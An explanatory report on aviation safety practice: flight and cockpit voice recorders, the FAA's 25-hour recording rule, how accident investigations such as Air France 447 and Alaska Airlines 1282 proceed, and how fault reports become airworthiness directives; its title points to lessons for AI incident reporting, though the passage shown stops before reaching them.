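# Flight recorders and shared fault reporting in aviation, and what they suggest for AI incidents

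## What does an airliner record, and what do the rules require?

A flight recorder, often called a black box, stores measurements or sounds from an aircraft so that people can work out what happened on board. A large airliner carries two recorders that can survive a crash. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, and the cockpit voice recorder stores cockpit sounds, including the pilots' speech. Many airliners also carry a quick access recorder, which has no crash protection. Airlines routinely download its data for their own analysis.

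Flight recorders are one part of a larger set of aviation safety practices. Manufacturers must report dangerous faults to the authorities, pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes in confidence, and rival airlines pool data from flights on which nothing went wrong. People who want AI developers to record and report their systems' failures often cite aviation as the model. It matters which of these practices they mean, because different people run them under different rules, and some are voluntary.

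### Regulators and investigators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which governments agree on common standards for flying. It cannot fine an airline, so each country has to write the standards into its own law and enforce them. The regulators that make and enforce safety rules are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe.

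The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates why accidents happen and recommends changes, but it cannot punish anyone or rewrite rules. An "accident" is an event that involves death, serious injury or major damage. An "incident" is an event that affected safety or could have done so, and a "near miss" is one that could have led to harm but did not.

One reason to keep the investigator separate from the regulator is that the regulator may have helped cause the accident. In January 2024, a Boeing 737 on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 lost a fuselage panel while climbing. The NTSB, in *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its factory staff. It also named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor, a finding the FAA would probably not have made about itself.

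The drawback of the separation is that good recommendations may never become requirements. In *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, the NTSB said that as of August 2024 it had been asking for cameras in airliner cockpits for 20 years, and the FAA still did not require them. The FAA had cited privacy, security and cost, among other concerns. When the FAA declines a recommendation, the NTSB can do little more than repeat it and publish a formal rating of the response, such as "Open—Unacceptable Response".

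### The flight data recorder

How much an American airliner must record depends on when it was built. The eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the current text of the federal regulation, lists 91 measurements, called parameters. Turbine-powered airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88. Those built after 18 August 2000 must record at least 57, those built after 11 October 1991 at least 34, and some older ones only 18. Newer Boeing 737s must also record the last three, which concern the yaw damper and the rudder. Many entries apply only "when an information source is installed", so an airline need not add a sensor just to record them. Some recorders store more than 1,000 readings beyond those required.

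Few of these values are informative alone, so investigators compare them. Suppose an aircraft pitched nose-down and did not recover. The list includes the pilots' pitch input, the force they applied to the control column and the position of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. If the pilots pulled and the elevator never moved, investigators would suspect the linkage or the hydraulics, and could start by checking the hydraulic pressure readings. If the elevator moved with nobody pulling or pushing, they would check whether the autopilot was on. If the elevator followed the pilots' input but the aircraft kept falling, they could use airspeed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) to see whether the wing had stalled, or lost much of its lift. Investigators can check engines in the same way, by comparing the position of the thrust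 lever with the thrust the engine delivered.

The recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the last 25 hours of data. The recorder stores raw values, so the airline must also keep the documents needed to convert them into feet, knots and degrees. After an accident that ends the flight, or another event that requires immediate notice to the NTSB, the airline must remove the recorder and keep the data for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB or the FAA asks.

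Manufacturers usually install both crash recorders in the tail, the part most likely to survive. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, each recorder can withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds, a fire of 1,100 degrees Celsius for 30 minutes, and water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet (about 6,100 metres). Each has a beacon that starts emitting an acoustic pulse on contact with water and can continue for 30 days. The beacon works down to 14,000 feet, so a recorder could survive intact in water too deep for its beacon to work.

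### The cockpit voice recorder

The voice recorder has four channels. Its main microphone is usually on the overhead panel between the two pilots and picks up other sounds as well as speech. An investigator can often work out how fast the engines were turning from the pitch of their noise, and a click may show when somebody moved a lever. The recorder also stores radio calls and the pilots' conversations with cabin and ground crew.

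The cockpit voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and stops when the power goes off or someone deactivates it. Once the memory is full, each new minute replaces the oldest one. The first voice recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes, according to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). For years the American minimum was two hours. An investigator could therefore have a full day of control positions but only the last two hours of what the pilots were saying.

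### The quick access recorder

The FAA does not require airlines to carry quick access recorders and sets no standard for surviving a crash for those they do carry. These recorders can still hold more useful data than the crash-protected flight data recorder. The NTSB, in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), relied on data from one to determine how the cabin pressure system behaved, because it stored more of the relevant parameters.

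The quick access recorder also helped explain how the panel that came off, a plug that fills an unused door opening, had stayed on for 154 earlier flights. It had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held it down. The recorder had data for the last nine flights, and Boeing engineers used the vertical accelerations to estimate how much the jolts of ordinary flying had reduced the plug's effective weight. At the lowest point, the 63-pound plug effectively weighed about 25 pounds. That fits the NTSB's finding that the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch, flight after flight, until it came free. If the aircraft had crashed and burned, this evidence might well have been lost.

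### Where the data go

American airlines must carry flight recorders and preserve the data in them. The data normally stay on the aircraft until somebody fetches them, and no central authority collects readings from every airliner to watch for trouble.

The quick access recorder belongs to the airline. The crash recorders also belong to the aircraft's owner or operator, but after an accident they go to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. If the NTSB is not taking part in an investigation, the FAA may take the voice recorder. The FAA has no standing access to the recordings. Once a voice recorder is back with its owner, the FAA has no control over what the owner does with the audio, which is one thing pilots' unions dislike about longer recordings.

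When Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, its full flight data was stored only on board. Finding the recorders took almost two years and cost $40 million, according to ISHN's *NTSB calls for better ways to find aircraft accident sites* (2015). If the aircraft had been transmitting all its flight data, nobody would have needed to search the seabed for them.

Cases like this are rare. In *Aircraft Data Access and Retrieval Systems* (2022), the FAA reviewed 303 NTSB accident reports from 2008 to 2019 and found that investigators had recovered both recorders every time. The FAA was arguing there against the expense of an additional underwater locator, and its count covers only the NTSB's own reports, so it excludes Air France 447, which the French safety investigator (the BEA) handled. Investigators can also recover a recorder without recovering the recording. The FAA's later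 list of events whose cockpit audio was lost includes five accidents from those same years.

### Four separate arrangements

Recorders that investigators read after a crash are the best-known way in which aviation learns from failure. Three others work alongside them.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the information | Who reads it | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash recordings | The airline, from the two protected recorders | The safety investigator | Yes |
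| Compulsory fault reports | Chiefly the manufacturer | The regulator | Yes |
| Confidential personal reports | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | A trusted intermediary (in the United States, the space agency NASA) | No |
| Pooled routine data | Airlines, largely from quick access recorders | A trusted intermediary, which gives the airlines combined results | No |

A trusted intermediary holds confidential reports for others and has neither enforcement powers nor a commercial stake in the reports. It works with de-identified data, which has had the names of people and companies removed. The regulator, by contrast, can issue an airworthiness directive if a fault report points to an unsafe condition in a whole type of aircraft. The directive is a public, legally binding order to correct the condition.

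The compulsory arrangements in the table mostly cover things that have already gone wrong or faults that a manufacturer has already found. The voluntary ones cover ordinary operations, where most mistakes do no harm and an outsider would never hear of them.

### From 2 hours of sound to 25

On 2 February 2026 the FAA raised the minimum length of a cockpit voice recording from 2 hours to 25 for newly built aircraft. The change took a long time, and was made because a loop that keeps only the last two hours of sound works badly for some kinds of event.

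Two hours of recording is usually enough after a crash, because the impact cuts the electrical power and stops the recorder, leaving the last two hours in its memory. After a near miss, however, the aircraft lands normally and taxis to the gate with its electrical systems on, so the recorder keeps recording new sound over the evidence. The aircraft may even take off again before anyone has grasped how serious the event was.

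In July 2017, the crew of an Air Canada Airbus A320 cleared to land at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where other airliners were waiting, instead of the runway beside it. They descended to 100 feet above the ground and passed over some of those aircraft before climbing away. By the time the NTSB heard of it 46 hours later, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio, and with it any direct evidence of what the pilots thought they were looking at or how tired they sounded. In October 2018, the NTSB recommended 25-hour voice recorders for all new aircraft required to carry one.

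Overwritten audio continued to hamper investigations after that recommendation, and by June 2025 the NTSB could list 22 cases. Ten were runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. In one, at Austin in February 2023, investigators lost the recordings from both aircraft.

Alaska Airlines 1282 is also on the list. The door plug blew out at about 14,830 feet after take-off from Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew flew back and landed safely. Alaska told pilots in its manual to pull the voice recorder's circuit breaker after such an event, if they could, but nobody did. A maintenance team went out to do it but was too late. "It was right at about the two-hour mark", the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in the Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice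 recorder* (2024).

The NTSB established the cause without the audio, using the wreckage, the factory's records and interviews. But it could not determine why the people on board had such trouble talking to one another. The captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to speak over the interphone and failed. Without the recording, investigators could not tell whether the roar of air explained the failure or whether the equipment or the training was also at fault, each of which would call for a different remedy.

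Europe had moved earlier. EASA and ICAO both require 25-hour recorders on aircraft that weigh more than 27,000 kilograms at take-off and left the factory after 1 January 2021 (ICAO's standard covers commercial transport only). In the United States, Congress acted before the FAA had finished its own rule. The FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024 set dates for airliners, and the FAA's rule then added smaller aircraft. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators of August 2026, gives the dates as they now stand:

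| Aircraft | When a 25-hour recorder becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| New aircraft in airline service, and new airliner types with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft below 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing aircraft in airline service, and existing airliner types with 30 or more seats | By 16 May 2030 |

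The second and third rows apply only to aircraft that already had to carry a voice recorder. The FAA first proposed a single one-year deadline for everyone, but conceded the 2029 date after makers of business jets protested that their lighter models had never had to meet the international standard. Bombardier called including those models "a big challenge", FlightGlobal reported.

A 25-hour recorder adds little to the price of a new airliner. The FAA found that it costs up to $5,209 more than a two-hour one, in 2024 dollars. At the top of that range, the total comes to $69.7 million over 20 years, after discounting future costs at 7% a year. The FAA had no data from which to estimate how many accidents the longer recordings would prevent, so it calculated how many prevented deaths would justify the cost. American transport officials value a prevented death at $13.7 million, so five would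 roughly cover the rule's cost. The FAA says that they could come "at any time in the next 20 years", which is generous, since benefits late in the period should be discounted in the same way as the costs.

The main dispute was over fitting new recorders to existing aircraft. An airline that orders a new aircraft pays only the difference in price between two models of recorder, but the owner of an existing aircraft has to buy a whole new unit, which the FAA estimated at about $25,000. The FAA counted 23,273 aircraft in the current fleet, for a total of about $582 million before labour. The NTSB counted 13,500, which would come to about $338 million at the same unit price. L3Harris, which makes recorders and would have gained from the extra sales, counted 8,243 and thought $25,000 was too high. The counts differ mostly because they covered different aircraft. The NTSB left out aircraft with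 fewer than ten passenger seats, and so missed small two-pilot types and freighters that do need a voice recorder. L3Harris looked only at commercial aircraft.

The FAA seems to have the better argument about the size of the fleet, but the NTSB had the stronger one about safety. Aircraft can stay in service for decades, so a rule that covers only new ones takes decades to reach the whole fleet. The aircraft on flight 1282 was almost new, and the FAA's original proposal would not have applied to it.

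The FAA left retrofitting out of its rule, partly because of the expense and partly because Congress had already dealt with it. The 2024 Act requires airlines to retrofit their existing aircraft by 16 May 2030, and the FAA accepts that it can enforce this deadline without a rule of its own. The Act also requires the FAA to update its regulations to match by May 2027. It does not cover older business jets and other small aircraft, so these can keep two-hour recorders for as long as they fly.

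The dates have not changed since February. In May 2026 the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction Amendment* (2026) corrected wording and paragraph numbers without changing the substance. In July the FAA issued a safety alert advising crews and maintenance teams to cut power to the voice recorder after a reportable event, according to Godlewski's *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (2026).

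The NTSB asked the FAA in 2002 to make operators adopt a procedure like the one in that alert, and the FAA replied in 2003 with a notice that advised them to. After flight 1282 the NTSB asked again for a requirement, but the alert only advises operators to adopt the procedure. Alaska Airlines had the instruction in its manual on the night of the blowout, so there is some reason to doubt that more written instructions will help much. The airline has since made dispatchers and maintenance controllers responsible for the circuit breaker along with the pilots, which the NTSB thinks would probably have saved the recording. Until 2030, on any airliner that still has a two-hour recorder, the sound of a near miss will survive only if a pilot, dispatcher or maintenance controller remembers to have the circuit breaker pulled in time.

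## Who reads the recorders after an accident, and what follows from it?

When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down investigates, and that country's safety investigator takes control of the recorders. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) sets these rules for accidents and, for all but the smallest aircraft, for "serious incidents", in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen. ICAO's examples include attempted landings on a taxiway, so the Air Canada near miss at San Francisco would qualify.

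### Who takes part

The investigating country must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where the airline has its main office. Each may appoint an accredited representative, normally from its own safety investigation agency, and the representative can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. If a Boeing crashes in Asia, for example, the NTSB can send an investigator, with Boeing engineers as advisers. A country whose citizens died may also send an expert, but with fewer rights.

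Accredited representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the reading of the recorders and join discussions about the cause. They need the investigating country's consent to disclose what they learn.

If an aircraft crashes in international waters, the country of registration investigates. Air France 447 was registered in France, so France led the investigation even though the conduct of two companies based there, Airbus and Air France, was in question. Annex 13 requires the investigator to be independent of the aviation authorities, but allows it to come from a country with a stake in the outcome.

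Prosecutors may want the recorders too. ICAO requires the safety investigation to be separate from any proceedings to assign blame, but both may need the same memory chip. ICAO suggests that a court official carry the recordings to the laboratory, so that they stay in legal custody while the investigators read them.

### From memory chip to transcript

Many countries have no laboratory that can read a damaged recorder, so they ask another country for help. ICAO considers airlines' replay equipment inadequate for this work. It advises against powering up a recorder or copying its data before it reaches the laboratory, because either could damage the recording. Technicians there may have to take the recorder apart and read the memory module directly.

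ICAO also recommends that one laboratory read both recorders, because each helps to check and time the other. The flight data recorder registers when a pilot presses the radio transmit switch, and the voice recorder stores what the pilot then says. Investigators use several of these transmissions to align the two recordings and to see whether one runs slightly fast or slow. Air traffic control records the same calls with the time of day, so investigators can work out when each event happened. They can then see, for example, what a pilot did with the controls in the second after a warning sounded.

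The transcript takes more negotiation. In the United States, the NTSB brings together people from the FAA, the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers and the pilots' union. They listen to the recording and try to agree on who said what. A pilot who knew the captain may recognise his voice, and an engineer may recognise a chime. The NTSB does not release the audio to the public.

### From draft to recommendation

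The investigator sends a draft report to the countries that took part, which normally have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigator must then either include the substance of their comments in the report or, if the commenting country prefers, attach the comments to it. A country that disagrees about the cause can therefore put its objection on record, but it cannot block the report.

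ICAO wants the final report published within 12 months if possible. If the report takes longer, the investigator must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. The NTSB usually aims for 12 to 24 months, according to its *The Investigative Process*.

Investigators can issue urgent recommendations before the final report. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the airspace that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). The investigation ended in early 2026.

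A government that receives a recommendation from another country's investigator must reply within 90 days, saying what it is doing or planning to do, or why it will not act.

### The American party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees and handles about 1,200 or about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, depending on which of its web pages is used. It cannot keep a specialist on every aircraft and engine, so it borrows them from the organisations involved. NTSB's *The Party System* (2025) describes how the agency designates companies and other bodies as "parties" to an investigation. Their technical staff join groups on subjects such as engines, structures or maintenance records, and an NTSB investigator leads each group. The FAA is a party to every aviation investigation by law, and the NTSB chooses the others.

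The case for the system is that the manufacturer knows the aircraft best. An outside engineer could spend months working out how the manufacturer assembled a part, which one of its employees could explain in an afternoon. The manufacturer also learns what went wrong early enough to start fixing it before the report is finished.

The argument against involving the manufacturer is that it may be sued over the crash. Its engineers help collect facts that will later count for or against the company, and they may know of evidence that the NTSB does not know to ask for.

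This happened after TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996. Investigators suspected that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre tank. Boeing told them it had no studies that proved or disproved the theory, but it had withheld a study of vapour combustion in the military version of the 747. The RAND Corporation, which reviewed the NTSB's methods at the agency's request, still concluded in 2000 that the party system was a key part of NTSB investigations. RAND was probably right that the NTSB could not manage without the manufacturers' knowledge. But when only the manufacturer has that knowledge, others can't easily notice what it has left out.

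The NTSB has several safeguards:

- Parties may not send lawyers or anyone else in a litigation role.
- They must not withhold relevant information, and NTSB investigators direct their work.
- They check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report.
- They may propose their own findings, but the NTSB publishes these, so outsiders can compare a company's explanation with the official one.
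- They may not discuss the investigation with the press without approval. NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024) even tells manufacturers not to insist that their equipment played no harmful role.

A party that breaks the rules can lose its status. In June 2024, after Boeing discussed the Alaska Airlines 1282 investigation with reporters, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from the inquiry but let it remain a party. The threat of expelling a manufacturer is weaker than it looks, because the NTSB would lose the expertise it brought the company in for.

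The ban on joining the analysis is probably the best of these protections, and is stricter than the international rule. Annex 13 lets accredited representatives attend discussions about causes, and lets their advisers help them as far as necessary. A manufacturer advising a representative may therefore get closer to the analysis in a foreign investigation than in an American one.

### Why recommendations do not bind

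Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and naming a cause does not assign fault. This is partly because a mechanic who expects investigators to help prosecute him has good reason to say little. Investigators also need to look at things a court might ignore. A confusing warning may need changing even if nobody is legally to blame because it met every rule in force when the manufacturer designed it.

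The NTSB began work in 1967 attached to the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Airways' *How NTSB aviation accident investigations work* explains that Congress separated the NTSB from the department in 1974 so that it could examine regulators as freely as it examined airlines. The NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would help without having to justify the cost, as the FAA must when it makes a new rule. If the NTSB could also write rules, it would eventually have to investigate accidents that its own rules had failed to prevent.

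Most NTSB recommendations lead to action. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 82.2% for 2008, and every figure since 1988 falls between 80.5% and 82.5%. The figures vary so little that they seem to be cumulative rather than separate rates for each year. About a decade later the share was still above 80%, according to ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations*.

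NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* gives the latest figures, which cover all forms of transport. In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, so 88% of those 76 were acceptable. That percentage leaves out recommendations that are still open, and they usually stay open for several years. For example, after a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington State in September 2022, the NTSB asked the manufacturer to improve its maintenance instructions for the part that had come loose. The NTSB was satisfied with the response and closed those recommendations in April 2026.

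The record looks worse for aviation rules alone. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had been closed as unacceptable or superseded. That figure overstates the refusals, because the NTSB also closes a recommendation as superseded when it issues a better version. But of the 187 recommendations still open, about a third were rated "unacceptable response".

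Cost comes up repeatedly in the letters between the two agencies. One recommendation, from 2016, would require flight data recorders and routine monitoring of their data on charter and air-taxi flights. The NTSB has repeated it five times, prompted by later crashes that killed at least 19 people. The NTSB argues that operators who looked at their flight data would notice bad habits before those habits killed anyone, though a recorder would not necessarily have saved the people in these crashes.

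The NTSB also uses publicity to press for action. Its investigation of the Washington collision produced 50 recommendations, and six months later its chair drew attention to those still open in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026).

### Air France 447

Air France 447 crashed on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA had some evidence before searchers found the recorders. In its last minutes the aircraft had automatically sent maintenance messages by satellite, which showed that its airspeed readings disagreed and that the autopilot had disconnected. Searchers also found floating wreckage, crushed in a way that indicated the aircraft had hit the water in one piece, belly first.

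The messages pointed to the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, which can ice over at high altitude. Within about three months, without waiting for the recorders, EASA had issued an airworthiness directive to replace the model of probe the aircraft carried. But other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely, and the BEA could not explain why this crew had not.

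Searchers recovered both recorders in May 2011, and the BEA could read them. After the autopilot disconnected, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, then fell for about three and a half minutes with its engines running. The invalid airspeed readings had lasted less than a minute. A stall warning had sounded, but on the voice recording none of the three pilots identified the stall.

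The data also showed that when the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the reading as invalid and that warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The pilots could have taken that as a sign that they were making things worse. Without the recorders, the BEA might well have blamed the probes and missed both the flaw in the warning's design and the gap in the pilots' training.

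Several of the BEA's recommendations reached the whole industry:

- **Locator beacons:** ICAO's standard now requires the beacons on flight recorders to transmit for 90 days instead of 30.
- **Tracking:** since 2018, ICAO's standards have required airlines to track large airliners over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. The disappearance of Malaysia Airlines 370 in 2014 did much to bring this about.
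- **Training:** airline pilots in Europe and the United States now practise recovering from stalls in simulators. In the United States, a crash near Buffalo in 2009 was the main reason.

The BEA also asked for cameras in cockpits, as the NTSB had been doing for years.

The criminal case went more slowly. A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus in April 2023 because prosecutors had not proved that the companies' conduct directly caused the crash, according to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster*. An appeal court heard the case in late 2025 and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reported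 that both planned to appeal, so the conviction may not be final.

The court found the companies guilty even though the flight data showed that a pilot had pulled the nose up, because it was deciding whether they had acted on risks they already knew about. Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* gives the court's reasons as the icing of the probes and the inadequate training of pilots. The BEA had covered both without having to decide who was guilty, and regulators had ordered the new probes almost 17 years before the verdict.

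### Jeju Air 2216

On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed at Muan, South Korea, with its wheels up. It ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment that contained concrete and supported a landing antenna. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. Both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact, apparently because they lost electrical power, so they missed nearly all of the emergency.

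The same problem had occurred on Swissair 111, whose recorders stopped nearly six minutes before it crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. According to *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), the American and Canadian investigators asked for voice recorders with ten minutes of independent power to be fitted to existing aircraft by 2005. The FAA agreed within days and promised a proposal by the end of that summer, but did not publish one until February 2005. Its final rule, in 2008, required backup power only on aircraft built from April 2010 onwards, and the Jeju Air 737 was built in 2009.

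Backup power would have kept only the cockpit voice recorder running, but the pilots' conversation in the missing four minutes might have explained most of their decisions. South Korea's investigators sent the damaged flight data recorder to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. They read the voice recorder in South Korea, but sent it to Washington too, as a check, after finding that the end was missing.

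Ground recordings supplied part of the missing sequence. The crew made their mayday call a few seconds after the recorders stopped, and the control tower recorded it. Cameras filmed the landing. Investigators found feathers and blood in both engines and used DNA to identify the birds as Baikal teal, a kind of duck. They could also take the engines apart to see how badly each was damaged. Grossi notes that investigators have also used memory chips from other aircraft equipment, which may survive a crash.

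Evidence of this kind is better at showing what happened to the aircraft than why the pilots acted as they did. In July 2025 the investigators told the victims' families that the crew had shut down the left engine, although the right one was more badly damaged. Reuters reported that the evidence included an engine switch found in the wreckage. The families objected that they had not seen the underlying data, and the investigators cancelled their plan to announce the finding publicly. The investigation board was then part of South Korea's transport ministry, which was also responsible for airport safety, so the families had reason to worry that the board would be harder on the pilots than on whoever had approved the embankment.

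## How does a fault found in one aircraft reach rival manufacturers?

Most faults come to light without a crash. Suppose a mechanic at an American airline finds a crack longer than the manufacturer allows in a metal fitting inside a wing. The airline can replace the fitting, but other aircraft of the same model may have the same crack. If the fitting came from an outside supplier, a rival manufacturer may have used it too. Aviation law works well for warning everyone who flies the same model, but much less well for warning the rival.

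### Who must report, and how soon

Two American and two European rules could require somebody to report a fault like this.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 121.703 (US) | Airlines | 17 listed kinds of failure, plus anything else the airline thinks may endanger an aircraft | 96 hours after the end of a daily reporting period |
| 14 CFR 21.3 (US) | Manufacturers and others who hold design approvals | Faults that have caused any of 13 listed events, and defects in delivered products that could | 24 hours after the company determines this |
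| Regulation 376/2014 (EU) | Aviation staff, then their employers | Events that may pose a significant risk | 72 hours for staff, then 72 for employers |
| Part 21 (EU) | Companies that design or make aircraft and parts | Faults that have led or may lead to an unsafe condition | 72 hours after the company identifies the possible unsafe condition |

The FAA's *Service difficulty reports*, the regulation for airlines, covers problems such as fires in flight, faulty emergency exits and cracks beyond the permitted size. Airlines have 96 hours to report a problem, counted from the end of a reporting period that runs from nine in the morning to nine the next morning. If a mechanic finds a crack at ten on a Monday, the period ends on Tuesday and the 96 hours run out on Saturday. A report due at the weekend can wait until Monday, so the FAA could hear of the crack a week after the mechanic found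 it.

The airline must identify the part, give the apparent cause, and describe what it did about the fault. It must file the report even if some details are missing, and send those details later. The FAA collects the reports in one place, according to its *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024). Each month airlines also send a summary of lesser mechanical trouble that interrupted flights and a count of engines they had to remove early.

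Manufacturers have less time to report a fault but more discretion over when that time starts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) includes engine failures, brake failures and significant structural defects among the 13 events. The 24 hours start only when the manufacturer determines that a fault has caused or could cause one of these events. The version reproduced by ARSA (2023), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, has the same wording. The regulation doesn't limit how long the company's engineers may take to decide. Boeing judged whether a known fault threatened safety before both the 737 MAX crashes and the crash of UPS flight 2976 in 2025.

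A manufacturer also need not report a failure that it attributes to poor maintenance, or one that somebody else has already reported. The second exception dates from the rule's creation in 1970. Companies that both operated aircraft and held design approvals complained that they would have to report the same failure twice, and the FAA agreed. But it rejected the suggestion that closer liaison or manufacturers' existing relationships with their customers could replace compulsory reports.

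The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) puts the first duty to report on individuals. A pilot, mechanic or design engineer has 72 hours after becoming aware of an event to report it, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority, so the two steps can take six days. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and should normally send final results within three months.

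Part 21, the European rule on design and production, adds duties for the company itself. If the hazard is immediate, such as when parts of an engine burst through its casing and damage the aircraft's structure, EASA wants the company to notify it by the fastest available means and then send a full written report within 72 hours. In other cases the company can take the full 72 hours to report. As in the United States, the period starts when the company makes its own judgement about the fault.

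In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-8A Occurrence reporting* tells those who find a dangerous fault to inform both the authority and the company that designed the aircraft. The designer of the cracked fitting would hear about it this way, but a competitor with a similar fitting would not.

### From a report to a legal order

Regulators receive far more reports than they can turn into orders. The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023) describes how the agency sorts them. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the FAA checks early for urgent problems that may need an emergency order. For airliners and business jets, the FAA then calculates the risk to the fleet using the method in its *TARAM Handbook*. Manufacturers also use this method, by agreement with the FAA.

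The calculation multiplies how often a fault occurs by how likely it is to end in disaster. Suppose the crack appears once in every 100,000 flight hours, and one crack in 100 would bring down an aircraft before anyone found it. The crack would then cause one crash in every 10 million flight hours. EASA's target for large aircraft is no more than one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours from all technical causes together, so this crack alone would reach the limit.

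Even then, EASA would not necessarily ground every aircraft while the manufacturer prepared a repair. Its guidance gives the example of an aircraft that spends a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk. The average risk over its whole life would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the normal level, which EASA thinks may be too much. It suggests allowing an average increase of about a third. An aircraft that flies for 27 years would reach that limit after one year at ten times the normal risk. The allowance also has to cover every other serious defect the aircraft has during its life.

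EASA lets the cost of a repair influence the timetable, but not justify a significant long-term breach of the safety target. If the FAA has only three reports of a crack, its estimate of how often the crack occurs could easily be several times too high or too low. The National Academies found that the FAA had no explicit guidance for its decision-makers on how to account for such uncertainty.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive only if it finds that an "unsafe condition exists in the product" and is "likely to exist or develop in other products" of the same type design. A type design is the approved design that every aircraft of one model must follow. A careless repair to one aircraft would therefore not usually justify a directive. But if the design made the mistake easy, other mechanics could make it too.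 In its guidance, EASA tells its staff to look for this.

A directive may require inspections, repairs or limits on how an airline uses the aircraft. Every flight by an aircraft that does not comply is a separate violation. An airline can propose a different fix, but needs the FAA's approval to use it.

The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and invites comments, but it can skip this step in an emergency. On 6 January 2024, the day after a door plug blew out on Alaska Airlines 1282, the FAA grounded about 171 Boeing 737-9s until airlines had inspected them. About two weeks later, it recommended inspections of the older 737-900ER, which has a plug of the same design, but did not require them.

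The manufacturer usually designs the remedy. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* makes the manufacturer responsible for developing the design change and building it into new aircraft. In Europe, the company proposes the correction and EASA approves it. Regulators therefore depend on the manufacturer's knowledge, much as the NTSB does under its party system.

### Telling other countries

When someone finds a fault in an aircraft, the country responsible for its design takes the lead. For a Boeing, that is the United States. For an Airbus, EASA acts on behalf of the EU's members. ICAO calls the compulsory instructions that these countries publish, such as airworthiness directives, "mandatory continuing airworthiness information".

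Other countries do not automatically have to copy the order. When EASA issues a directive on an Airbus, for instance, the FAA receives it, considers the problem and writes its own directive, binding under American law, for Airbuses on the American register.

Manufacturers also publish their own service bulletins, which can be hard to tell apart from instructions that a government has made compulsory. A working paper for ICAO's Assembly asked for guidance on the difference. Without it, an airline in a country with a small regulator may not know which instructions it can postpone.

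In these exchanges, authorities notify the countries whose airlines fly the affected aircraft. The American authorities tell Brazil about a fault in a Boeing's wing because Brazilian airlines fly Boeings. They have no similar duty to tell Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer, to check its own wings.

### What a competitor can find out

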